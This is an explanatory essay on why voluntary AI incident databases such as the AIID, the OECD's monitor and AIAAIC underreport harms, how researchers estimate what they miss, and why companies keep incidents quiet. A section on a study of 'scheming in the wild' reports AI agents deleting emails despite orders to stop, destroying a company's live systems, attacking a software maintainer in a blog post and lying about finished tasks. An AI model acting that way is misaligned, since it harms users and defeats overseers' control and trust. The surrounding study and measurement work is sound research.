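# Why voluntary AI incident databases underreport, and how reporting incentives could change

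## What counts as an AI incident, and how do the existing databases collect them?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a false face-recognition match getting the wrong person arrested, and a scammer cloning a daughter's voice to demand money from her mother. Since 2018 researchers, volunteers and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, have built public databases of such events so that engineers can avoid repeating mistakes and lawmakers can see what tends to go wrong. The best known are the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository.

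No law requires anyone to report incidents to these databases. They rely on published accounts, mostly news stories, so they miss failures that companies notice but don't disclose. Underreporting is the gap between the events that meet a reporting system's definition of an incident and the events it records. The size of that gap depends on the definition, which differs between databases.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

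In aviation, the model for the AIID, "incident" means something milder than it does in AI. Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduced the AIID to the public, explained the airline usage with a small cockpit fire. If the crew puts it out quickly, the event is an incident. If the fire burns someone first, it is an accident. People who write about AI mostly call the harmful event itself the incident. They would call the fire put out in time a near miss, meaning an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard requires only that harm could plausibly follow, even if nothing came close to going wrong.

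The AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, discussed the alternatives he had considered to the word "incident" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at the US standards institute NIST. He explained that "accidents" and "failures" leave out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" are too specific.

The OECD published its definitions in May 2024, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* repeats them. An incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

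- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to any of them is a hazard.

The AIID defines an incident differently, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A "near harm" is narrower than a near miss because something outside the system must have prevented the damage. An event counts as a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The database classifies a danger without a qualifying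 event separately, as an "issue".

A third definition comes from the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to report "serious incidents" to national authorities. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers events that lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover near misses.

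The table sorts five events by these definitions. The AIID column follows Atherton and McGregor's rules, and the other two follow only the wording of the texts.

| Event | AIID | OECD | EU "serious incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic system's error leads to a patient's death | Incident | Incident | Yes |
| A robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | No |
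| A robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually neither incident nor near harm | Hazard, if harm was plausible | No |
| A law firm files a motion with AI-generated errors | Incident | Incident, if the burden on the court and the parties fits one of the listed harms | Very unlikely |
| Researchers publish an attack that nobody has used | Issue | Hazard, if harm is plausible | No |

An event outside a database's definition of an incident does not count as underreported. AIID editors by default exclude benchmark failures, false outputs that stay inside testing, demonstrations of attacks without a victim, and ordinary service outages. Alarming model behavior in a developer's internal test therefore usually does not qualify as an incident. The AIID could in principle record every event within its scope and still hold very little of what AI companies see. A wider definition would make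 many more events eligible, but journalists would never hear of most of them, so the same set of records would cover a smaller share of eligible events.

### Published sources, confidential reports and compulsory reports

"Incident reporting" covers several different arrangements. A public database such as the AIID collects publicly available documents. In a confidential voluntary system, a person with inside knowledge, such as a pilot or a nurse, tells a trusted body what happened, and that body shares the lesson but not the person's name. Aviation has a long-running system of this kind. Under mandatory reporting, a law or permit requires a company to tell a regulator about certain events, and the public may or may not see the report.

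*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes a reporting system as a channel from people who know about an incident to institutions that are responsible for the product or oversee it. The public databases barely fit that description, because their editors don't oversee anyone. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, treats mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting as separate streams and recommends that the United States combine them.

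The "Submit" form on the AIID's website takes the web address and text of a document. It has no place for an internal log shared in confidence, although the button makes it easy to mistake the AIID for a confidential channel. If a company published an account of its own failure, the editors would rank it alongside court filings and regulators' notices as the best kind of source.

### One court filing in the AI Incident Database

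The AI Incident Database (AIID) began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. According to the database's account of its history, the compilers ran Google searches and opened the promising links on the first three pages of results. They left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm. They used aviation as a model, and also computer security's Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly known software weakness a fixed number so that everyone can cite it. AIID incidents are numbered for the same reason.

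Atherton and McGregor use Incident 1558 as an example throughout their guide. On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, and the motion contained legal errors generated by an AI tool.

A record like this starts with a submission, which anyone can make. The AI Incident Database urges people on its *About* page to submit when in doubt. A reader sending in a news article about the motion would enter the article's address, title, author, publication date and full text, mark it as documenting an incident or an issue, and leave the incident number blank if the event looks new. The incident date would be 9 April, the day of the filing, even if the article appeared later.

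An editor then searches the existing records and checks whether the source describes a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether that system helped cause what happened, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. The working test for causation is whether the same harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. The motion qualifies as an incident because the firm filed it, which burdened the court and the other parties. If a colleague had caught the errors in a private draft, the editors would normally have called it a product error or an issue.

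This check covers the source, and the editors do not investigate the incident itself. They record what public documents allege and use wording to show how well established the allegation is. In August, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed Incident 1558 under a title saying that the firm "reportedly" filed the motion. The model title in the October guide omits "reportedly". Editors may state an event directly once the institution concerned has admitted it.

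Editors then group the documents by event. The AIID calls each source document a "report" and the editors' short summary of the event behind it an "incident". A second newspaper's story about the motion, or a story about a later sanction, apology or lawsuit, becomes another report under incident 1558. By mid-May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports and its incident numbers had passed 1,470, an average of about four reports per incident. A different firm's faulty brief is a separate event, which could count as a "variant" of the first only if it involved the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. If nobody has named the tool, editors prefer to link the two records as related.

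In the last step, the editor classifies the incident by recording who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. The editor pairs each specific name with a reusable category, such as Sullivan & Cromwell with "law firms" and the parties in the case with "parties to legal proceedings". If no source identifies the developer, the editor must not guess. Outside groups have added finer classifications, but these cover only part of the collection. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 incidents had labels from a taxonomy of harms and 188 had labels from a taxonomy of technical causes, when the database held more than 750. A newer tool uses a language model to classify the harms and then rates their severity in a separate step. According to the AI Incident Database, the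 tool's developers withhold the commentary in the original articles from the second step because it had contributed to misclassification.

Very few people do the editorial work. The site names two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, and credits Atherton with 902 of the new incidents; the next named contributor has 93. One person's research interests can therefore visibly shape the collection. Between May and July 2026 the AIID added 148 incidents, up to number 1618. They included a cluster from Kosovo, which Atherton found after noticing stories about manipulated election videos there and working backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The date a record enters the database is also a poor guide to when the incident happened, since the new records included a wrongful arrest from 2021.

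### When one record holds thousands of harms

Deciding what counts as one incident can be harder than it was in the Sullivan & Cromwell case, and incident counts depend on these editorial decisions as much as on the number of harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families over several years. The AIID records this as a single incident, number 101, rather than one for each family. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. The guide also allows separate records for a disinformation campaign and a notable video within it, so the same harm can appear twice.

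The AIID treats stories about trends more strictly than it once did. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it chose to index harms spread across society even where no individual injury was visible. Their example was a record about YouTube recommending election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the result. Under the 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifiable events counts as an issue, and editors presume that forecasts do not belong in the incident collection.

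### How the OECD's monitor collects news automatically

AIM needs no submissions and usually no editor. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page dates AIM's first phase to 2023. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. AIM passes the groups tagged with AI topics through a series of language models. In the OECD's published method, a small model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incident, hazard or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the group takes the majority label. For example, if two of the three articles in an "incident" group are labelled as hazards, the group's label changes to hazard. Another model writes the title, summary and categories from three articles by different outlets.

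To catch duplicates, the software compares each new summary with those already in AIM, picks the ten most similar numerically, and has a language model judge whether any of them belongs with the new event. AIM gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to show up as separate events. The four-day window excludes much of what matters in a slow story, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's findings. In November 2026, AIM carried an entry, labelled as an incident, about Australia's plan for an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. An AIID editor would have attached that announcement to the June breach as a response.

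The OECD's *Event Registry data* note describes an older method, used until November 2024, built on a classifier trained on 766 positive examples and 996 deliberately difficult negative ones. On test sentences, the classifier found 90% of the AI incidents, and 89% of the sentences it flagged did describe incidents. Those are good scores for classifying news, but they don't measure how many incidents never made the news.

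The two projects differ most over trends and warnings. In the first days of December 2026, the hazards listed in the OECD's *AIM* included an interview in which Elon Musk warned of human extinction, a Danish central bank statement on cyber risk, and an automated attack on two Greek ministries that defenders had stopped. The Greek attack was a near miss in the ordinary sense, but it has the same label as Musk's opinion about the future, so AIM's hazard count doesn't show how many near misses there were. AIM also applies the incident label broadly. A month earlier, it had filed a survey as an incident because 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI said that their employers had later asked them back.

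AIM shows the software's reasoning under each entry, which makes such choices easy to inspect. On the site, the OECD calls AIM an "automated media discourse monitor". This description is fair, since the OECD does not independently verify the articles and its own analysis of the data is titled *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*. The OECD has also been planning to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions.

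AIM is the largest of the collections. The OECD site showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026, up from about 16,133 in late June, a net gain of about 22 a day. The total is about twelve times the AIID's highest number at the end of July. But the ratio is almost no evidence of which project records more harm, because AIM counts warnings as well as harms and can split one story into several entries, while the AIID groups many articles into one record.

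### The AIAAIC Repository

AIAAIC has a broader scope than the AIID or AIM. It includes controversies and covers algorithms and automation generally, with an emphasis on wider effects such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. In September 2024 it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues. Much like the AIID, it records ongoing disputes as issues rather than incidents. Paeth and colleagues note that AIAAIC and AIM index similar public reports to the AIID's, by different methods. The three collections therefore overlap, and adding their totals would count many events more than once.

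### What aviation has that these databases lack

The AI Incident Database's founders looked to aviation because of its strong safety record. According to the database's page on its criteria, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry continually examines itself.

Aviation's self-examination depends on law. Governments let airlines fly passengers on the condition that they carry flight recorders, report accidents, and leave wreckage in place until investigators have seen it. The investigators work for a public body, can demand records and question staff, and publish their conclusions about the cause. It also helps that a crashed airliner is hard to hide and that the authorities know roughly how many flights took off.

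Most AI systems are released to the public without a comparable licence, so such duties can't be made a condition of one. The evidence is stored on the developer's or the customer's computers, and a chatbot's bad advice leaves no physical trace. AI incidents also lack the clear definitions used in aviation, and the AIID's editors revise their criteria as new cases arrive. CSET's proposal includes a public agency to investigate AI incidents, which would provide part of what is missing.

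An agency of that kind would still find gaps. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an outsider, such as how a company configured its system, from facts that nobody can recover because the logs recorded too little or someone destroyed them. They expect the second problem to persist under compulsory reporting. A database built from published sources has both problems. The AIID's editors can record that a motion contained AI-generated errors and what the firm or the court has since published about them, but they cannot make the firm hand over its drafts or explain why its checks failed.

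## How much do the databases miss, and how can anyone tell?

The public databases hold only a fraction of AI incidents, and nobody has measured how large that fraction is. Measuring it directly would require counting the incidents that nobody recorded. Researchers have instead traced where events are lost before they reach a database, estimated the total for a single type of harm from other data, and searched for incidents in places where journalists rarely look. Epidemiologists also estimate totals from the overlap between two lists, but this method works badly when both lists come from the news.

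### Where events drop out

A news-based database records an event only if somebody notices the harm, realises that an AI system was involved, and discloses it. A news outlet then has to cover the story, and a contributor or a program has to enter it in the database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe this process as a funnel. They add that a record of the harm has to survive and that the event has to fit the database's scope.

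Moderate losses along this route compound into a very large total loss. Suppose 10,000 events of some kind happen in a year. The pass rates in this table are invented.

| Stage | Share that passes | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 70% | 7,000 |
| Somebody attributes it to AI | 60% | 4,200 |
| Somebody discloses it | 50% | 2,100 |
| A news outlet covers it | 50% | 1,050 |
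| The database enters it | 60% | 630 |

The database ends up with 6.3% of the events, although at least half of those that reach each stage get through it. Even if editors entered every event the news covered, the database would have 1,050 records and would still miss the other 8,950 events.

The same multiplication distorts comparisons between harms. If events involving a more conspicuous harm passed each stage 95% of the time, about 7,700 of 10,000 would reach the database, twelve times as many as in the table. Anyone comparing the two counts would think the conspicuous harm was twelve times as common, even though both happened equally often.

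Mengesha and colleagues rank types of harm by how likely they are to reach a database, though they don't put numbers on the stages. A fatal driverless-car collision that a regulator investigates has a high chance, as does a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States. Cases of algorithmic bias that go to court rank in the middle. A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes ranks near the bottom. No claimant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

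Companies disclose very little, even about incidents that are already public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AIM into 9,001 distinct incidents, then searched 18,229 filings that 328 of the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In those filings, the companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This is a narrow test, because securities law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may have discussed incidents elsewhere. But official responses are also rare in the AIID, which began tagging those from developers and deployers in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found one for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then. Neither figure covers events that only the companies noticed.

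### Why a raw count is hard to read

The number of records in a database is the product of three things:

records = usage base × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, one use in 1,000 causes harm, and a database records 10% of the harms. The database will have 100 records for that year. If it has 200 for the next year, use may have doubled, the harm rate may have doubled, or more press coverage may have led the database to record 20% of the harms instead of 10%. The count would also be 200 if use quadrupled while the harm rate halved.

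Changes in how reports are collected also affect the counts. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, grouped the AIID's news reports by topic and date. They attributed a dip in 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not a real fall in incidents. Reports surged in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT increased both chatbot use and press interest in chatbots, so no one can tell from the surge alone whether AI was doing more harm per use.

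Separating the three factors requires knowing how much a system is used, and most AI systems have no public usage figure. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether police facial recognition was leading to more wrongful arrests per use. They found about 60,000 searches by seven US federal agencies up to April 2023, but state and local police run most of the searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs. The researchers instead used the share of jurisdictions whose police use the technology. It was 20% in a 2020 sample of 268 cities, and they projected 25% to 56% for 2025. They concluded that the evidence could not support an answer.

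Incident rates are even harder to estimate for crimes that use AI, because the calculation requires the number of attempts, and attackers don't disclose the ones that fail. Driverless cars are an unusually easy case because their operators publish some mileage.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage for the most advanced AI models. This comparison can show whether recorded incidents are growing faster than use, but not how many incidents went unrecorded.

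### Chatbots and self-harm

The most detailed attempt to compare a database with an outside estimate concerns suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm ended up with the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them. The estimate includes these conversations whether or not anyone was hurt afterwards.

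A language model first searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) and found two full matches for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given bad answers, and three described a general pattern, including one about OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thinking.

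AIM returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and stories about patterns. The larger database therefore held fewer usable cases than the smaller one.

No source counts failing conversations, so the researchers built an estimate in three steps:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI services was between 60% and 75%. Scaling up gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
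2. **Conversations about suicide or self-harm.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every week, this gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Failures.** From OpenAI's published test results, the researchers inferred that about 60% of responses were undesired up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

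| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AIID | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated failing conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Failing conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7, while all conversations of this kind grew by a factor of about 3. Harm per conversation was therefore 1.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.57, of its level a year earlier. (The paper prints this fraction upside down.) Chatbots got better at handling these conversations, but people had so many more of them that the total number of failures still rose. Someone who saw only the AIID's counts of two and six cases might well have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

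The 4 million are conversations, while the six are cases of people who were harmed or in danger of harm, so dividing six by 4 million doesn't give a reporting rate. Most failing conversations presumably ended without harm or near harm, which puts them outside the AIID's scope. A reporting rate would require the number of people who were harmed after such a conversation, which the calculation doesn't produce.

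The 4 million figure is also rough. I think its weakest part is probably the 60% failure rate. OpenAI ran its tests on what it called "challenging" conversations, and a chatbot presumably does better on ordinary ones, which would make the estimate too high. The researchers also had no results for the models in use before GPT-4o, and OpenAI gave some of its results only as graphs or relative changes.

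The 0.15% is one company's figure from one moment, but the estimate applies it to two years and to all of that company's competitors. By May 2026, Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. The 0.15% is also a share of users, not conversations, so someone who had five such conversations in a week is counted once.

The comparison between the two years is more reliable than the totals. The 0.15% multiplies both the failing conversations and all conversations, so it cancels out of the ratio. If the true figure were 0.05% in both years, the 2025 total would fall to about 1.3 million, but the ratio would still be 0.57. The ratio depends mostly on whether newer models respond better, as OpenAI's tests found, and whether other companies' models improved at a similar pace.

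Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that let each harm estimate be wrong by a factor of two and each conversation estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave 58.6% weight to the conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell, 9.8% to the conclusion that both rose, and 31.6% to "unclassifiable".

### What the news covers

Researchers can directly measure which events the news media favor when they have an independent count of events, as they do for natural disasters. Eisensee and Strömberg found in 2007 that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in US media, according to *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025). There is no independent count of AI incidents, so studies of AI news can show only which topics get more of the coverage.

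*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzes 12,385 English-language news articles that describe negative effects of AI. The articles came from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to select them from a larger collection and to sort the effects into seven categories of risk. On a test sample, the model's sorting agreed well with the researchers' own, with an F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90 out of 1.

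The mix of topics varied by country. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The share covering deliberate misuse of AI ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. "Human-computer interaction", which includes relying too much on an AI system and using it unsafely, was the least covered category in every country and appeared in 9.3% of articles overall. Many of the self-harm conversations would fall into this category, so the press gave the least coverage to a type of harm that is also very hard for outsiders to observe.

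The same researchers compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. An article could mention several risks, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Risk mentioned | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
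| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The table understates the difference, because the two groups of outlets covered different stories within the same category. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets wrote about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, and about chatbots being biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and about the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a false face-recognition match. A database that relied on one group of outlets would collect different incidents from one that relied on the other.

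*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a wider study by the same team, found a similar imbalance between topics in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries. About half (50.6%) mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations. Only 7.2% mentioned threats to humanity's existence, and 1.9% mentioned environmental damage. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones did (9.1% against 6.8%) and the environment less (0.7% against 2.4%). These numbers are less reliable than those from the six-country study because the model's sorting was much less accurate (F1 score of 0.60).

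In both studies, the researchers could retrieve only the articles that were free to read, about 18% of those on their list in the six-country study and 26% in the other. They also read only English, so they couldn't measure how much an English-speaking contributor would miss in the Polish or Indonesian press. Atherton's cluster of Kosovo cases, which came from the local press, suggests it could be a lot. A topic's small share of the coverage could mean either that journalists neglect it or that it is rare.

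Attention also shifts over time. Chen and colleagues found that robot mishaps were one of the most prominent groups of AIID reports between 2015 and 2018 and then faded, while stories about self-driving cars kept growing. The OECD sorted AIM's media reports into 14 themes and found that some themes' share of the coverage grew, some shrank, and some fluctuated. A theme's share can shrink without a drop in incidents if coverage of other themes grows faster.

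Coverage is uneven even among the incidents in the AIID. Richards and colleagues counted between one and 58 reports per incident. An incident with a single report would be missing from the database if one journalist hadn't covered it or one contributor hadn't come across the article.

### Searching public posts for scheming

Some AI incidents leave evidence online that journalists never pick up. Users who catch an AI agent doing something alarming often post a screenshot. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched such posts for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users didn't intend. They also included behaviour that met only one part of this definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

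The researchers, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, collected 3.39 million posts from X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that scheming or related behaviour was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

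In one of them, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. In another, a coding agent ran a command that destroyed a company's live systems, including two and a half years of student submissions. In the only incident to score 8, a volunteer rejected an agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source software package, and the agent responded with a blog post attacking him by name.

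Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the AIID had captured "only a small fraction" of these incidents, though they don't give a number. They think newspapers pass over most such cases because the cases are technical and nobody dies. I find that convincing, but some of the gap comes from the definitions. An agent that lies about having finished a task fits the researchers' description of scheming, but if the lie is harmless, it falls outside the AIID's scope. The destroyed student submissions would clearly fall within that scope.

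Screenshots in the posts are easy to fake. A link to a shared chat is much harder to fake, but it covers only conversations in a chat window and usually not what an agent did on somebody's computer. The researchers instructed the scoring model to give lower scores to jokes, advertising and anything with a likely innocent explanation. They also compared its scores on 52 posts with those of two human experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's scores agreed with the experts' joint score at 0.77, while the experts' scores agreed with each other at 0.70. This shows that the model scores posts much as an expert would, but not that the posts are true.

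Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counts, which means the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. The researchers concede that many of the worst cases, including the deleted databases, may come from an agent misunderstanding its instructions. This matters less for a count of AI incidents than for a count of scheming, because a deleted database is a loss to its owner either way.

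Merging posts about the same incident is also error-prone. One viral case, the deleted emails, accounted for 112 posts. But the software also combined six unrelated stories about Claude deleting data into one incident, and the researchers had to separate them by hand. They manually checked only the groups with three or more posts.

Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. So more talk about scheming doesn't explain the rise on its own. Wider use of AI agents might explain it, since several popular ones came out during those months and the researchers had no figure for how much people used them.

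The 698 incidents are probably an undercount too. X is only one platform, its users are unusually technical, and developers who see an agent misbehave at their own company often can't post about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that only AI developers' internal monitoring data could show how much higher the true number is.

### Estimating a total from two lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease their records have missed.

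Suppose that one database lists 200 incidents of some type, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, then its 150 records imply a total of 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500. The general formula is:

estimated total = (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ overlap

The two lists together hold 290 different incidents, so the estimate implies that both have missed another 210.

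The calculation works only if the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other incident to be on the second. Two databases that both draw on the news are far from independent. Suppose 5,000 incidents happened and 500 of them got into the news. One database picks up 40% of those 500, or 200, and the other picks up 30%, or 150. If they choose independently among the news stories, they will share 12%, or 60. These are the same numbers as in the first example, so the formula again gives 500. That is the correct number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the other 4,500.

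The real estimate would probably be even lower. A big story is likely to get into both databases and a small one into neither, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce, which lowers the estimated total. Matching errors can raise it, because the overlap looks too small if nobody notices that two differently worded records describe the same event. AIM's duplicate entries make such errors a real risk.

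Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 epidemiology paper on capture-recapture but don't apply the method to AI incidents. There seems to be no published capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents.

The headline totals of studies that combine the databases cannot be used to estimate how many incidents are missed, because such an estimate relies on the duplicates, which the studies remove. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 incidents, 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from AIM, but they merged AIM records with their duplicates in the other two databases, so the totals don't show the overlap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates in the same way from a collection of 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

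A better second list would come from a source other than the news. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public incidents with private data from their policyholders. A company claims on its insurance because it has lost money, whether or not a reporter has heard about it, so the AIID's overlap with claims would be more informative than its overlap with AIM. Large losses would still be more likely to lead to both a claim and a news story, and people without insurance would be on neither list.

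### Is there an overall reporting rate?

No one appears to have published a figure for the share of AI incidents that get recorded. Chen and colleagues say that the total number of incidents cannot be extrapolated from the AIID.

A single figure for the share of incidents recorded might not be much use anyway. It would average fatal driverless-car crashes, most of which probably get recorded, with biased credit scores, almost none of which do. It would also change with the mix of harms, even if each type of incident were as likely to be recorded as before.

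Reporting rates for particular harms are more realistic to estimate. For fraud, researchers can ask a sample of the public whether they have been defrauded, and then ask the victims whom they told. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles consumer complaints. Mengesha and colleagues apply this figure to investment scams that rely on deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices). In 2025 the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. If 4.8% of the victims complained, there were about 90,000 victims.

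The researchers found 21 matching records of deepfake investment scams in the AIID for the same year. Some of those records cover many victims, some of the 4,400 complaints may not have involved a deepfake, and the surveys are older than the technology. A new survey asking people specifically about AI scams would remove much of the guesswork without relying on journalists or the companies whose tools the scammers used.

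## Why would a company that finds an incident not report it?

A company that runs an AI system can usually see what went wrong better than anyone else, because it has the logs, the users' complaints and the engineers. But reporting an incident can bring lawsuits and bad press, and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Unless the law requires a report, a company that expects the incident to stay secret often has more to lose by reporting it than by keeping quiet.

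### Lawsuits, bad publicity and competitors

During the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant internal documents. Suppose an engineer writes a memo explaining that a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself because the team had skipped a test. The memo would help colleagues prevent a second case, but it would also give the user's family written evidence that the company could have prevented the first. A more honest and detailed memo would be more useful to both the colleagues and the family.

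Publicity can hurt a company even if nobody sues, because customers may leave and regulators may start asking questions. A company that reports alone also looks worse than competitors that have had the same failures and said nothing, so each has a reason to wait for the others. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists this coordination problem among the main obstacles to reporting by developers, along with reputational harm, legal liability and the risk of exposing trade secrets.

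Trade secrets can discourage reporting because a useful report needs a lot of detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that finding out why an AI agent failed may require its activity logs, information about its tools, and its chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts). The voluntary databases usually have none of this information.

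Competitors could learn from a company's incident report without paying for the investigation or admitting their own failures. Suppose a report would save ten other companies $2 million each by sparing them the same mistake. The company that found the incident gets none of that $20 million, so it may stay silent even if reporting would cost it only $5 million. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers who contribute reports should receive other developers' reports. This could work for a closed exchange, but not for a public database that anyone can read.

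Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already exchange security information under an agreement signed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but is limited to national security and public safety risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, found few details of how companies use it. In November 2025, the institute also looked for a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found no information about one at any of the five.

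### Why the AI Incident Database's partners never arrived

Sean McGregor founded the AIID expecting companies and governments to collect incidents too and share them. The "Collaborative" in Responsible AI Collaborative refers to this plan. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, an essay published in June, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years the shared system has not developed as he had hoped.

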